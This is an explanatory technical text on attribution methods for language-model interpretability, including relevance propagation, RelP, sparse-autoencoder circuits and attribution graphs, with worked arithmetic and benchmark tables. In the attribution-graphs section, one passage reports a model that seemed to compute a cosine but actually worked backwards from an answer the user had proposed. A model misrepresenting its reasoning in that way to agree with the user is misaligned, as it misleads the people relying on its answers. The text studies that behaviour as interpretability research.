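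## How does relevance propagation assign credit, and is it more accurate?

Integrated gradients improves on a single gradient by averaging many of them, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass so that one pass is enough. LRP starts with the output score and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it. Each kind of operation has its own rule for this division.

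### Dividing up a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to explain image classifiers. Their main requirement was conservation: the relevances in every layer must add up to the output score. They also proposed a way to satisfy it, which is to divide a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to that unit. If input i has activation a_i and a weight w_ik to unit k, then

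z_k = sum over i of a_i w_ik

R_i = sum over k of (a_i w_ik / z_k) R_k

Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit, so z = 4, and the unit has a relevance of 2. The first input gets 6/4 × 2 = 3 and the second gets −2/4 × 2 = −1. The second score is negative because that input's contribution has the opposite sign to z.

Conservation doesn't guarantee sensible scores. In a counterexample equivalent to one from Bach and colleagues, two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2. If we divide the output in proportion to the absolute contributions, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2 as required. But the second input gets positive credit even though it lowered the output. The scores 3 and −1 also add up to 2 and are clearly better. Many sets of rules satisfy conservation, so researchers still have to test whether a given set produces accurate scores.

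The proportional rule also produces large scores when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into scores of 50 and −49. A common variant, the ε-rule, limits this by adding a small number to the denominator.

In a linear network, LRP gives the same scores as multiplying each activation by its gradient. To see why, suppose the relevance of unit k is z_k g_k, where g_k is the gradient of the output with respect to z_k. Substituting this into the formula cancels z_k and leaves

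R_i = a_i × (sum over k of w_ik g_k)

The sum in brackets is the gradient with respect to a_i. LRP and ordinary gradients therefore differ only in how they treat nonlinear operations. In a transformer, these are normalisation, attention, and the activation function and product inside a gated MLP.

### Freezing the normalisation scale

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early use of LRP on transformers, scored attention heads. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that gradient times activation violates conservation in two places in a transformer, layer normalisation and attention.

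Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the input barely changes the output. The gradient in the direction of the input is therefore close to zero, and the scores of the input coordinates add up to almost zero, however large the output is. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

RMSNorm is a version of normalisation that divides a vector by its root mean square. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.54, so the output is about (0.85, 1.13). When attributing the first output coordinate, 0.85, gradient times activation gives +0.54 to the first input and −0.54 to the second. The second score is negative because a larger second input would increase the divisor. Ali and colleagues instead treat the divisor as a constant, which gives 0.85 to the first input and 0 to the second, so the scores add up to the output coordinate.

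This rule, often called the LN-rule, makes the estimate of a patching effect exact if the patch changes the direction of the vector but not its size. For example, if patching turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the first output coordinate rises by 0.28. The LN-rule predicts 0.28 and the gradient predicts 0.32. But if patching turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), the root mean square drops to 2.12 and the first output coordinate rises from 0.85 to 1.41. The LN-rule predicts no change, while the gradient predicts a rise of 0.54, close to the actual rise of 0.57. Freezing the scale should therefore work best when the residual stream is about the same size on both prompts, as it probably is when they differ by one word.

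### Freezing the attention weights

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight:

output = A_1 v_1 + A_2 v_2 + …

In an attention head, the input affects both the values and the attention weights. Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times activation fails to conserve relevance when the two are correlated, and they are likely to be, since both depend on the same tokens. Their AH-rule treats the attention weights as constants, which makes the output linear in the values, so the proportional rule applies.

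The drawback of freezing attention weights is that units get no credit for changing where a head attends. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 1 and 0, so the output is 0.9. If patching an earlier neuron swaps the weights, the output falls to 0.1, a true effect of −0.8. With frozen weights, the neuron's estimated effect through this head is 0.

Ali and colleagues tested the two rules by adding words to a blank text in order of relevance and averaging the classifier's probability for the correct class along the way. A higher score means the probability rose faster. On one set of film reviews, gradient times activation scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalisation scale to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. On a second set of reviews, freezing only the attention weights lowered the score from 0.920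 to 0.911. Almost all of the improvement on both datasets came from the normalisation rule.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that these early rules did not cover the MLP blocks, which contain the neurons.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the frozen normalisation scale but objected to freezing the attention weights, because the queries and keys then get no relevance. They pass relevance back through the softmax instead. If x_i is the attention score of token i, s_i is its weight after the softmax, and R_i is the relevance of that weight, the score receives

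x_i (R_i − s_i × sum over j of R_j)

These values usually don't add up to the relevance that came in. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is correct, because a softmax over N tokens gives each token a weight of 1/N even when every score is zero. Part of the output therefore doesn't come from the scores, and they assign that part to a bias term.

Earlier researchers made the softmax conserve relevance exactly, which can make the relevance scores extremely large. The softmax turns an attention score of zero into a positive weight, so a rule that conserves relevance can assign credit to that zero. The proportional rule for the preceding layer then divides by it. When Achtibat and colleagues applied two such rules to Llama 2 7B on a question about Mount Everest, the relevance scores became so large that the map of the text looked like random noise.

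Relevance propagation also needs a rule for the product of an attention weight and a value, which is zero if either factor is zero. One way to divide the credit is to start with both factors at zero, set them to their actual values one at a time, and average each factor's contribution over the possible orders. For 2 × 3 = 6, whichever factor is set second adds the whole 6, so each gets 3 on average. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing a total among contributors. For a product of N factors, each gets 1/N of the relevance.

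The main test was again on input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from most to least relevant and then from least to most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means that the scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, they reported these results:

| Method | Area between the curves |
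|---|---|
| Random order | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 |
| Frozen attention weights and frozen gate | 7.85 |
| Attention rules replaced with those of AttnLRP | 9.49 |
| Gated MLP rule replaced as well | 10.93 |

The last three rows show how much each rule contributes. The "frozen gate" version treats the gate side of each gated MLP as constant and assigns all the relevance to the up side, while AttnLRP divides it evenly between the two sides. Both versions conserve relevance through the product, so conservation is not a reason to prefer either one, but the difference of 1.44 is evidence for the even split.

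LRP propagates relevance from the output back to the input tokens and computes a score for each neuron along the way. In Phi-1.5, a small model with ungated MLPs, Achtibat and colleagues looked for the neurons behind the completion "Arctic" after "The ice bear lives in the". They identified a neuron in layer 17 that was activated most by texts about cold temperatures. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron in layer 18 that promotes words about sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This shows that relevance scores can help find neurons with a recognisable causal role. But they chose the example and changed two neurons at once, so the result doesn't show how accurate the scores are for neurons in general.

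### The activation function and the half rule

A gated MLP needs two rules. Write g for the gate side of a neuron, u for the up side and σ for the logistic function. The neuron's activation is

h = SiLU(g) × u = σ(g) × g × u

The first rule, known as the identity rule, freezes σ(g) at its current value, which we can call s. The activation is then s × g × u, where g and u are both linear in the MLP's input x. The gradient of h with respect to x has two parts, one through g and one through u:

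gradient of h = s u × (gradient of g) + s g × (gradient of u)

Multiplying each gradient by x and adding up the coordinates turns the gradient of g back into g and the gradient of u back into u. The total is therefore

s u g + s g u = 2h

Suppose s = 0.9, g = 2 and u = 3. The neuron's activation is 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 5.4, but gradient times input assigns 5.4 to the gate side and 5.4 to the up side, for a total of 10.8. The half rule divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two such quantities, so each side gets 2.7 and the total equals the activation of 5.4.

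Arora and colleagues also derive the factor of two from Euler's theorem. With s frozen, doubling x doubles both g and u, which multiplies h by four, so h is a homogeneous function of degree 2. By Euler's theorem, gradient times input for a function of degree k adds up to k times the output. Without the half rule, relevance would therefore double each time it passed through a gated MLP, and the relevance of a path through five of them would be multiplied by 32.

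None of this changes the forward pass. To freeze a quantity, a programmer tells the software to ignore it when computing gradients, but the software still uses its ordinary value to compute the output. The half rule works in the same way, because the program replaces the product g × u with

½ (g × u) + ½ Freeze(g × u)

This has the same value as before but half the gradient. In the example, the neuron's activation is 5.4 with or without the rules, and the model's logits do not change either. Arora and colleagues call the result a replacement model. Unlike a model with transcoders, it has no reconstruction error, so it reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt in question.

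| Operation | Forward pass | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x_i / root mean square of x | the root mean square |
| Attention | A_1 v_1 + A_2 v_2 + … | the weights A |
| SiLU | g × σ(g) | σ(g) |
| Product in a gated MLP | g × u | half of the product |

The rules for a gated MLP determine how credit passes through its neurons to earlier layers. They don't affect the scores of those neurons, because we measure a neuron after the gating multiplication. A neuron's score depends instead on the rules for all the layers after it.

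The rules also have to suit the architecture, so a new kind of layer may need a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by applying rules to the basic operations in the graph that automatic differentiation software records during the forward pass. Conservation may not be exact even with a rule for every layer. Ali and colleagues found small violations, which they attribute to constant bias terms in linear layers. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods also lose the relevance of positional encodings, which represent the order of the tokens.

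### When frozen factors are more accurate than gradients

Freezing σ(g) replaces the slope of the SiLU curve at the current point with the slope of a straight line from that point to the origin, so the estimated effect of setting g to zero is exact. For example, at g = −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum of about −0.28 and its gradient is zero. Setting g to zero raises the output by about 0.28, but the gradient-based estimate of this change is zero. With σ(g) frozen at about 0.218, the estimate is 0.218 × 1.28, or about 0.28, which is correct.

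The ordinary gradient usually predicts the effect of a small change better than the frozen factor does. If g moves from 2 to 1, SiLU falls by 1.03. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.09, and the frozen factor predicts 0.88. For a ReLU, the frozen factor equals the gradient, since both are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. LRP therefore doesn't fix the false negative from the previous section, in which a ReLU was flat at the starting point.

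Here, as in GIM, the half rule suits a baseline of zero better than two similar prompts. In the example with an activation of 5.4, suppose patching halves the MLP's input, so that g falls to 1 and u to 1.5. With s still at 0.9, the activation falls by 4.05. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 5.4 and the halved gradient a fall of 2.7, so each is off by 1.35. The half rule is more accurate than the ordinary gradient only if the patch removes more than half of the input.

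### RelP: relevance as an estimate of patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used these rules to estimate the effects of activation patching. Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, was one of the authors. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula for attribution patching and replaces the gradient with the LRP coefficient ρ, which is the gradient in the replacement model. For a pair of prompts, the score of a neuron with activation v is

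score = (v_patch − v_clean) × ρ

The activation of the neuron in the previous section rises by 2.0 from "The teacher" to "The teachers". If its ρ is 0.3, the estimated effect is 2.0 × 0.3 = +0.6. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Arora and colleagues developed the method at about the same time, and adopted the name. They subtract the activations in the opposite order, so their scores have the opposite sign. When there is no second prompt, they compare the neuron with zero:

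score = v × ρ

The same neuron has an activation of 0.5 on "The teacher", so it scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 there. The two versions can select different neurons, because a neuron with the same activation on both prompts has a paired score of exactly zero but may have a large score against the zero baseline. The paired version is therefore better for finding what distinguishes singular from plural, and the zero baseline is better for finding everything that contributes to the logits of one prompt.

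Conservation holds for the zero baseline, but the scores of all the neurons in the model don't add up to the output. Some relevance bypasses the neurons through the residual stream, and relevance that passes through several neurons counts towards the score of each. Scores add up to the output only for a set of units that every path crosses exactly once, such as the residual stream after one layer.

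### Scoring the connections between neurons

To draw a circuit as a graph, researchers also need to know how much one neuron affects another. Arora and colleagues use the same formula with the target neuron in place of the output. If the source neuron has activation v_s and the target has activation v_t,

edge score = v_s × (gradient of v_t with respect to v_s in the replacement model)

This measures how much of the target's activation comes from the source. To find out how much the connection matters for the output, they take the source's share of the activation and multiply it by the target's own score:

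flow = (edge score / v_t) × score of the target

Suppose the source's activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.5, so the edge score is 1. If the target's activation, v_t, is 4, the source accounts for a quarter of it. If the target's score is 3.0, the flow is a quarter of that, or 0.75. Because the edge score is divided by v_t, the source would still account for a quarter if the target's activation were −4 and the edge score −1.

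The source can affect the target directly, through the residual stream and attention, or indirectly, by changing neurons in the layers between them. The total effect includes both. Arora and colleagues isolate the direct effect by blocking the gradient through the MLPs in those layers.

In a graph, the total effect counts some contributions twice. Suppose the target's activation of 4 consists of 1 from the token embeddings, 1 directly from the source and 2 from an intermediate neuron that only the source activates. Direct effects give edge scores of 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4. With total effects, the source's edge score is 3 because it also includes the 2 that passes through the intermediate neuron, so the three scores add up to 6. Arora and colleagues use direct effects for the edges of their circuits.

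### The indirect object test

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on indirect object identification, using 100 prompt pairs and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names, which changes the correct completion. The metric is the difference between the two names' logits. The numbers below are correlations with the effects measured by activation patching, rounded to two decimals. Each cell gives attribution patching first and RelP second.

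| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
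| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest difference is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching has a correlation of 0.006 and RelP has 0.956. For attention outputs, RelP is much better only in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. Its gain is at most about 0.03 in five other models, and attribution patching is slightly better in GPT-2 Small. RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62.

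This test uses a different version of RelP from the one Arora and colleagues use. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights in any model, although they list that rule. They used the half rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, because the other models have no gated MLPs. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the whole improvement therefore comes from freezing the normalisation scale and the factor in the activation function. The test provides no evidence about freezing attention weights, which could work badly on a task where the model has to attend to the right name.

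It also doesn't measure how accurate RelP is for single neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over the coordinates of each vector, giving one score for each layer's MLP output at each token position. Errors on individual coordinates can cancel in the sum. The coordinates of an MLP output also aren't neurons in the sense used here.

RelP improves most on attribution patching where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. Attribution patching makes large errors for the whole residual stream but small ones for neurons after the nonlinearity, at least in ungated models, so RelP has much less room to improve on it for those neurons.

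A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores have the right size. If every RelP score were exactly half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Such scores would be enough for ranking units, which is what researchers need to build a circuit, but not for predicting the effect of an intervention. Conversely, one very bad estimate for a layer with a large effect can make the correlation low even if the other estimates are good, so the figure of 0.006 doesn't show that attribution patching is useless for every layer of GPT-2 Large.

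The existing evidence for RelP on neurons is indirect. Both groups used it to choose neurons for subject-verb agreement circuits and measured how faithful the circuits were, but neither compared each neuron's score with its patching effect.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the circuit localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It asks a method to rank the connections between a model's attention heads and whole MLP layers, builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking, and measures how faithful they are. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a second, altered prompt. The score is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1:

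score = average over circuit sizes of |1 − faithfulness|

Suppose circuits with up to 20% of the connections have a faithfulness of 0.5 and all larger ones have a faithfulness of 1. The score is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. Lower scores are better, and a circuit can worsen the score by performing either better or worse than the full model.

These results are for Llama 3.1. Arora and colleagues averaged the RelP scores over three runs and took the other scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark. ARC is a set of science questions with an easy version and a challenging version.

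| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
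| Node attribution patching | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that RelP is the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark, with the best score on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. But it leads alone only on ARC Challenge. Three other methods match its 0.01 on the indirect object task, and both versions of EAP-IG match its 0.00 on arithmetic. On ARC Easy, two methods share the best score, so RelP's second-best score puts it third.

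On average, RelP is no better than edge attribution patching, the simplest method in the comparison apart from those that score nodes. Both averages are 0.08 in the table. Computed from the rounded entries, they are 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for edge attribution patching, a difference small enough to be due to rounding. Arora and colleagues report only the best of several RelP variants, which slightly favours their method. RelP seems to match plain gradients here and do slightly better than integrated gradients, using a single backward pass.

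In this table, switching between scoring nodes and scoring edges affects the results far more than changing the gradient rule. Attribution patching averages 0.45 when it scores nodes and 0.08 when it scores edges. The RelP result is for edges between large components, so it doesn't show how well the method ranks individual neurons.

The comparison also leaves out GIM, which Edin and colleagues reported as the best method on this track. GIM resembles RelP in that both freeze the normalisation scale and halve the gradient through a product. They differ mainly in attention, where GIM flattens the weights during the backward pass and the version of RelP that Arora and colleagues describe freezes them. GIM did well on the benchmark despite inaccurate scores for the most important attention heads, so a good benchmark score for RelP is weak evidence that its individual scores are accurate.

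## How are outputs attributed to sparse autoencoder latents?

The formulas that score neurons can also score latents. But latents are not part of the model, so researchers first have to add them to its computation. Marks and colleagues do this by rewriting each activation vector as its SAE reconstruction plus an error term, which is whatever the reconstruction misses. They then score every latent and error term, keep those that score above a threshold, and connect them to form a sparse feature circuit.

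### Rewriting, scoring and connecting

For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the embeddings and three in each of the six layers: on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs. At each place they set

x = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + … + b + ε

where ε is the error node. The right side equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same, but the software can now compute separate gradients for the latents and the error node.

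The gradient calculation for latents has to treat ε, the SAE's reconstruction error, as a constant. Otherwise, raising latent i by 1 would add its decoder vector v_i to the reconstruction and subtract v_i from ε. These changes would cancel, so every latent would have a gradient of zero. With ε held constant, though, gradients could reach earlier layers only through the SAE. Marks and colleagues therefore copy the gradient past the SAE unchanged, so that earlier nodes get the same scores as they would without the SAE.

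The gradient for a latent is the dot product of its direction v_i and the gradient for x. Suppose x has two coordinates and its gradient is (0.5, −0.2). A latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) then has a gradient of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. If its activation rises from 1 to 3 between the two prompts, attribution patching gives it a score of 0.14 × 2 = 0.28. If the error node changes by (0.1, 0.3), its score is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. The two scores add up to 0.27, the score of the whole vector x.

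Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most latents and error nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients with ten steps for their circuits. When there was no second prompt, they measured the effect of setting each node to zero.

They average the scores over many examples and keep the nodes whose average is far enough from zero. If the sentences follow a template, the same latent at two token positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, they first add up each latent's scores over all positions. The weight of an edge from node u to a later node d is

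(gradient of the metric with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (change in u)

The second gradient holds all the nodes between u and d constant, so the edge covers only the direct effect. A second threshold removes weak edges.

One of the circuits found by Marks and colleagues explains how Pythia-70M chooses between "has" and "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and some later latents promote any matching verb form. Others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model needs the subject's number again. Gemma-2-2B uses a similar circuit, with additional latents that track a noun phrase's number until the phrase ends. They kept these circuits small enough to label by hand. The Pythia circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

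The zero baseline also made it possible to build circuits for thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found in ordinary text. One cluster contained sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Its circuit combines latents that copy a number from a repeated pattern with latents that move from one number to the next, so what looked like a single skill involves several mechanisms.

### What happens without the error nodes

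An error node counts as one node, but in Pythia-70M it is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted. Much of a circuit's faithfulness could therefore come from its error nodes. To check, Marks and colleagues removed error nodes and measured faithfulness again. When they removed all of them, including the residual stream's, faithfulness fell sharply and stayed well below 1 however many latents they added. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced faithfulness much less.

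The same pattern appears when SAE reconstructions replace the activations in Pythia-70M one place at a time. Marks and colleagues reported these ranges over the six layers:

| Where the SAE is | Variance explained | Increase in prediction loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 | 93–99% |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 | 88–99% |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 | 92–97% |

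The SAEs explain similar shares of the variance in all three places, but their errors in the residual stream harm the model's performance far more. This is probably because the stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, while an attention or MLP output is only one term in the stream's sum. The difference is hard to see in the last column, which measures the harm relative to that of setting the whole activation to zero, because doing so is much more harmful in the residual stream.

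*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B and also found that the residual stream's error nodes matter most. Its faithfulness scores need some caution because they average a ratio computed for each prompt, and that ratio can become extreme when the full model barely prefers the correct verb. When those prompts were dropped, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. The formula of Marks and colleagues avoids extreme ratios by averaging the metric before dividing, but it can hide a split like this one.

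Some error nodes may contain partly computed features. If a model builds up a feature such as "plural subject" over several layers, an SAE might have a latent for the finished feature but none for the intermediate steps, which would then be part of the error. The project's researchers proposed this explanation, but they call it speculative and do not all agree with it. If it is right, a larger dictionary at each layer might not be enough to remove the error nodes.

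However, Marks and colleagues found that ablating a few latents could eliminate the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. The error nodes are necessary for the full behaviour but cannot produce it alone.

### Attribution graphs

When an MLP block sits between two SAEs, the edge from a latent in one to a latent in the other passes through the block's nonlinearity, so the gradient is only accurate for small changes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) avoids this by using a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents replace the MLP neurons. It also freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt, so the path from one latent to the next is linear.

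The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

edge = z_s × (d_s · J e_t)

where z_s is the source's activation, d_s its output weights, e_t the target's input weights, and J the linear map through the frozen attention and normalisation between them. If the source contributes to several layers before the target, its edge adds up those contributions. Suppose a target receives edges of 0.8 and 0.9 from two latents and 0.5 from an error node, and has a bias of −0.3. Its score before the activation function is then exactly 1.9.

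The graph has an error node at every layer and token position. As in a sparse feature circuit, these nodes add back what the learned units miss, so the graph ends in the model's actual logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an output can't be traced back past them.

A graph of all the active latents on a prompt is too large to inspect, so the next step is to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

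A + A² + A³ + …

If a latent supplies 5% of a logit's input directly, and 25% of the input to another latent that supplies 40% of the logit's input, its influence on the logit is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.15. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, then removes edges in a similar way. Because the method uses absolute values, two inputs that cancel each other both count as important.

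*What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a case in which a model appeared to have calculated the cosine of a large number. The attribution graph suggested that the model had guessed, working backwards from an answer the user had proposed. The post also notes that error nodes often carry a considerable share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

Because the method freezes attention, as relevance propagation does, the graph cannot show why a head attended to a token. The graph is also exact only for the given prompt, and its edges are no longer guaranteed to be exact under any intervention that would change the attention weights.

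### The cost of the dictionaries

Unlike neurons, which are already part of the model, SAEs have to be trained separately. Marks and colleagues trained each of their Pythia-70M SAEs on about 2 billion tokens. An SAE with 32,768 latents for a vector of 512 numbers has about 34 million weights, so the 19 SAEs have roughly 640 million in total, about nine times as many as Pythia-70M itself. Cross-layer transcoders grow faster with depth, because each latent needs a set of output weights for every layer it contributes to. In an 18-layer model, a latent needs 9.5 sets on average.

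SAEs have to be trained only once, and public collections such as Gemma Scope spare most researchers from training their own. But a new model needs new SAEs, and Marks and colleagues called SAE training the main bottleneck to applying their method to larger models.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reduces the computation needed by putting SAEs only in the residual stream, and only at intervals. It also replaces the score threshold with a learned mask that selects which latents to keep. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. However, the circuits do not show what happens in the layers between SAEs.

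### Interventions change which latents are active

A further problem with latents is that a small change in the scores of a TopK SAE can switch one latent off and another on. Neurons don't have this problem, because a slight change in a neuron's input changes its activation only slightly.

Suppose k is 2, so only the two latents with the highest scores are active, and the encoder gives latents A, B and C the scores 3.00, 1.20 and 1.15. An intervention at an earlier layer lowers B's score to 1.10 and raises C's to 1.20. C replaces B as an active latent, so B's activation falls from 1.20 to zero and C's rises from zero to 1.20, although neither score changed by more than 0.10. A graph that keeps the original selection of active latents predicts a fall of 0.10 for B and no change for C.

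Li measured how often this happens in five pairs of public TopK SAEs, each pair covering the residual stream at two neighbouring layers of a Pythia model. At each of 512 token positions, Li set every active latent in the earlier SAE to zero, one at a time, and checked which latents became active in the later SAE. The set of active latents in the later SAE changed in 74 to 89% of cases. Reducing a latent by only a tenth still changed the set in 19 to 25% of cases.

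This happens because many latents have scores close to the cutoff. The cutoff is only 6 to 15% of the highest score, and the nearest inactive latent is usually just below it. When the selection changed, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations.

Li calls a latent's distance from the cutoff its margin, and proposes a margin graph that accounts for the cutoff. The graph uses the same gradients as a standard attribution graph to predict how every latent's score will change, even if the latent is inactive, and then selects the top k again. In the example, it would predict that C replaces B. The prediction is exact if the model's layer is linear along the intervention.

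The table shows the median error after zeroing one latent, as a share of the true change in activations. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Model and layers | Selection rule | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 to 5 | TopK | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
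| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), 3 to 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last row shows that the problem depends on the selection rule. A ReLU latent's activation rises from zero without a jump when it switches on. The latents that switched on or off in the ReLU pair accounted for only 5% of the change. That pair has the same training settings as the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia-70M, so the problem probably has little effect on their Pythia circuits. JumpReLU latents, like those in Gemma Scope, jump at their thresholds, but Li did not measure them or any transcoders.

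When Li removed all 16 active latents at once from the Pythia-70M SAE at layer 3, the margin graph had a slightly higher error than the standard graph (0.670 against 0.631). The margin graph was also slower than recomputing the layer exactly, taking 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-centre GPU, compared with 2.9 milliseconds.

### Why better latents gave worse outputs

Li then tested whether predicting the latents more accurately also helps to predict the model's output, using subject-verb agreement and the Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4. For each intervention at layer 3, Li put the predicted latents into the model at layer 4, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from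 predicting no change.

The explanation lies in the error node, which the test kept at its value from before the intervention. Return to latents A, B and C, and suppose that their directions are perpendicular and each score measures how much of that direction the activation vector contains. The vector contains 1.20 of B's direction and 1.15 of C's before the intervention. Since C is inactive, its 1.15 is in the error node. After the intervention, the true amounts are 1.10 and 1.20. Here is what each graph puts into the model:

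| | B's direction | C's direction |
|---|---|---|
| True amount | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Standard graph | 1.10 from the latent | 1.15 from the old error node |
| Margin graph | 0 | 1.20 from the latent + 1.15 from the old error node = 2.35 |

The margin graph predicts the latents perfectly, but the old error node makes the model include C almost twice and omit B. The standard graph predicts the wrong latents, though its activation vector is nearly correct. In the real SAEs, the latents that switched on or off produced a vector change that was a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own change, and the change in the error node cancelled the excess.

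An error node can therefore change during an intervention, so researchers can't treat it as a fixed remainder. If the test had updated it along with the latents, perfectly predicted latents would have given the exact output. The same problem appears when predictions pass through two layers. Using only the latents at the middle layer gave an error of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, while following the residual stream through both layers gave an error of 0.053. Li's output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs in a very small model, but the arithmetic applies to any SAE whose latents jump.

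The cutoff also makes graphs depend on the random starting point of SAE training. Li trained SAEs from different starting points and tried to rewrite one SAE's graph in terms of another's latents. This recovered 85% of the graph's squared size when the second graph kept every latent, and 47% when it kept only the active ones. Most of the unrecovered part was on latents just below the cutoff. So two graphs can look different partly because each leaves out latents that the other includes.

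### Scores from activations alone

Many researchers score latents by how closely their activations track a behaviour, then change the high-scoring latents to control it, without first computing their effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show that we cannot in general predict what an intervention will do from such discovery scores.

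Suppose two latents always have the same activation and only the second affects the output. A regression of the output on the first latent has a slope of 1, but changing the first latent alone does nothing. Observing more ordinary prompts can't reveal this, because the two latents never differ, but the gradient of the output with respect to the first latent is zero even on a single prompt.

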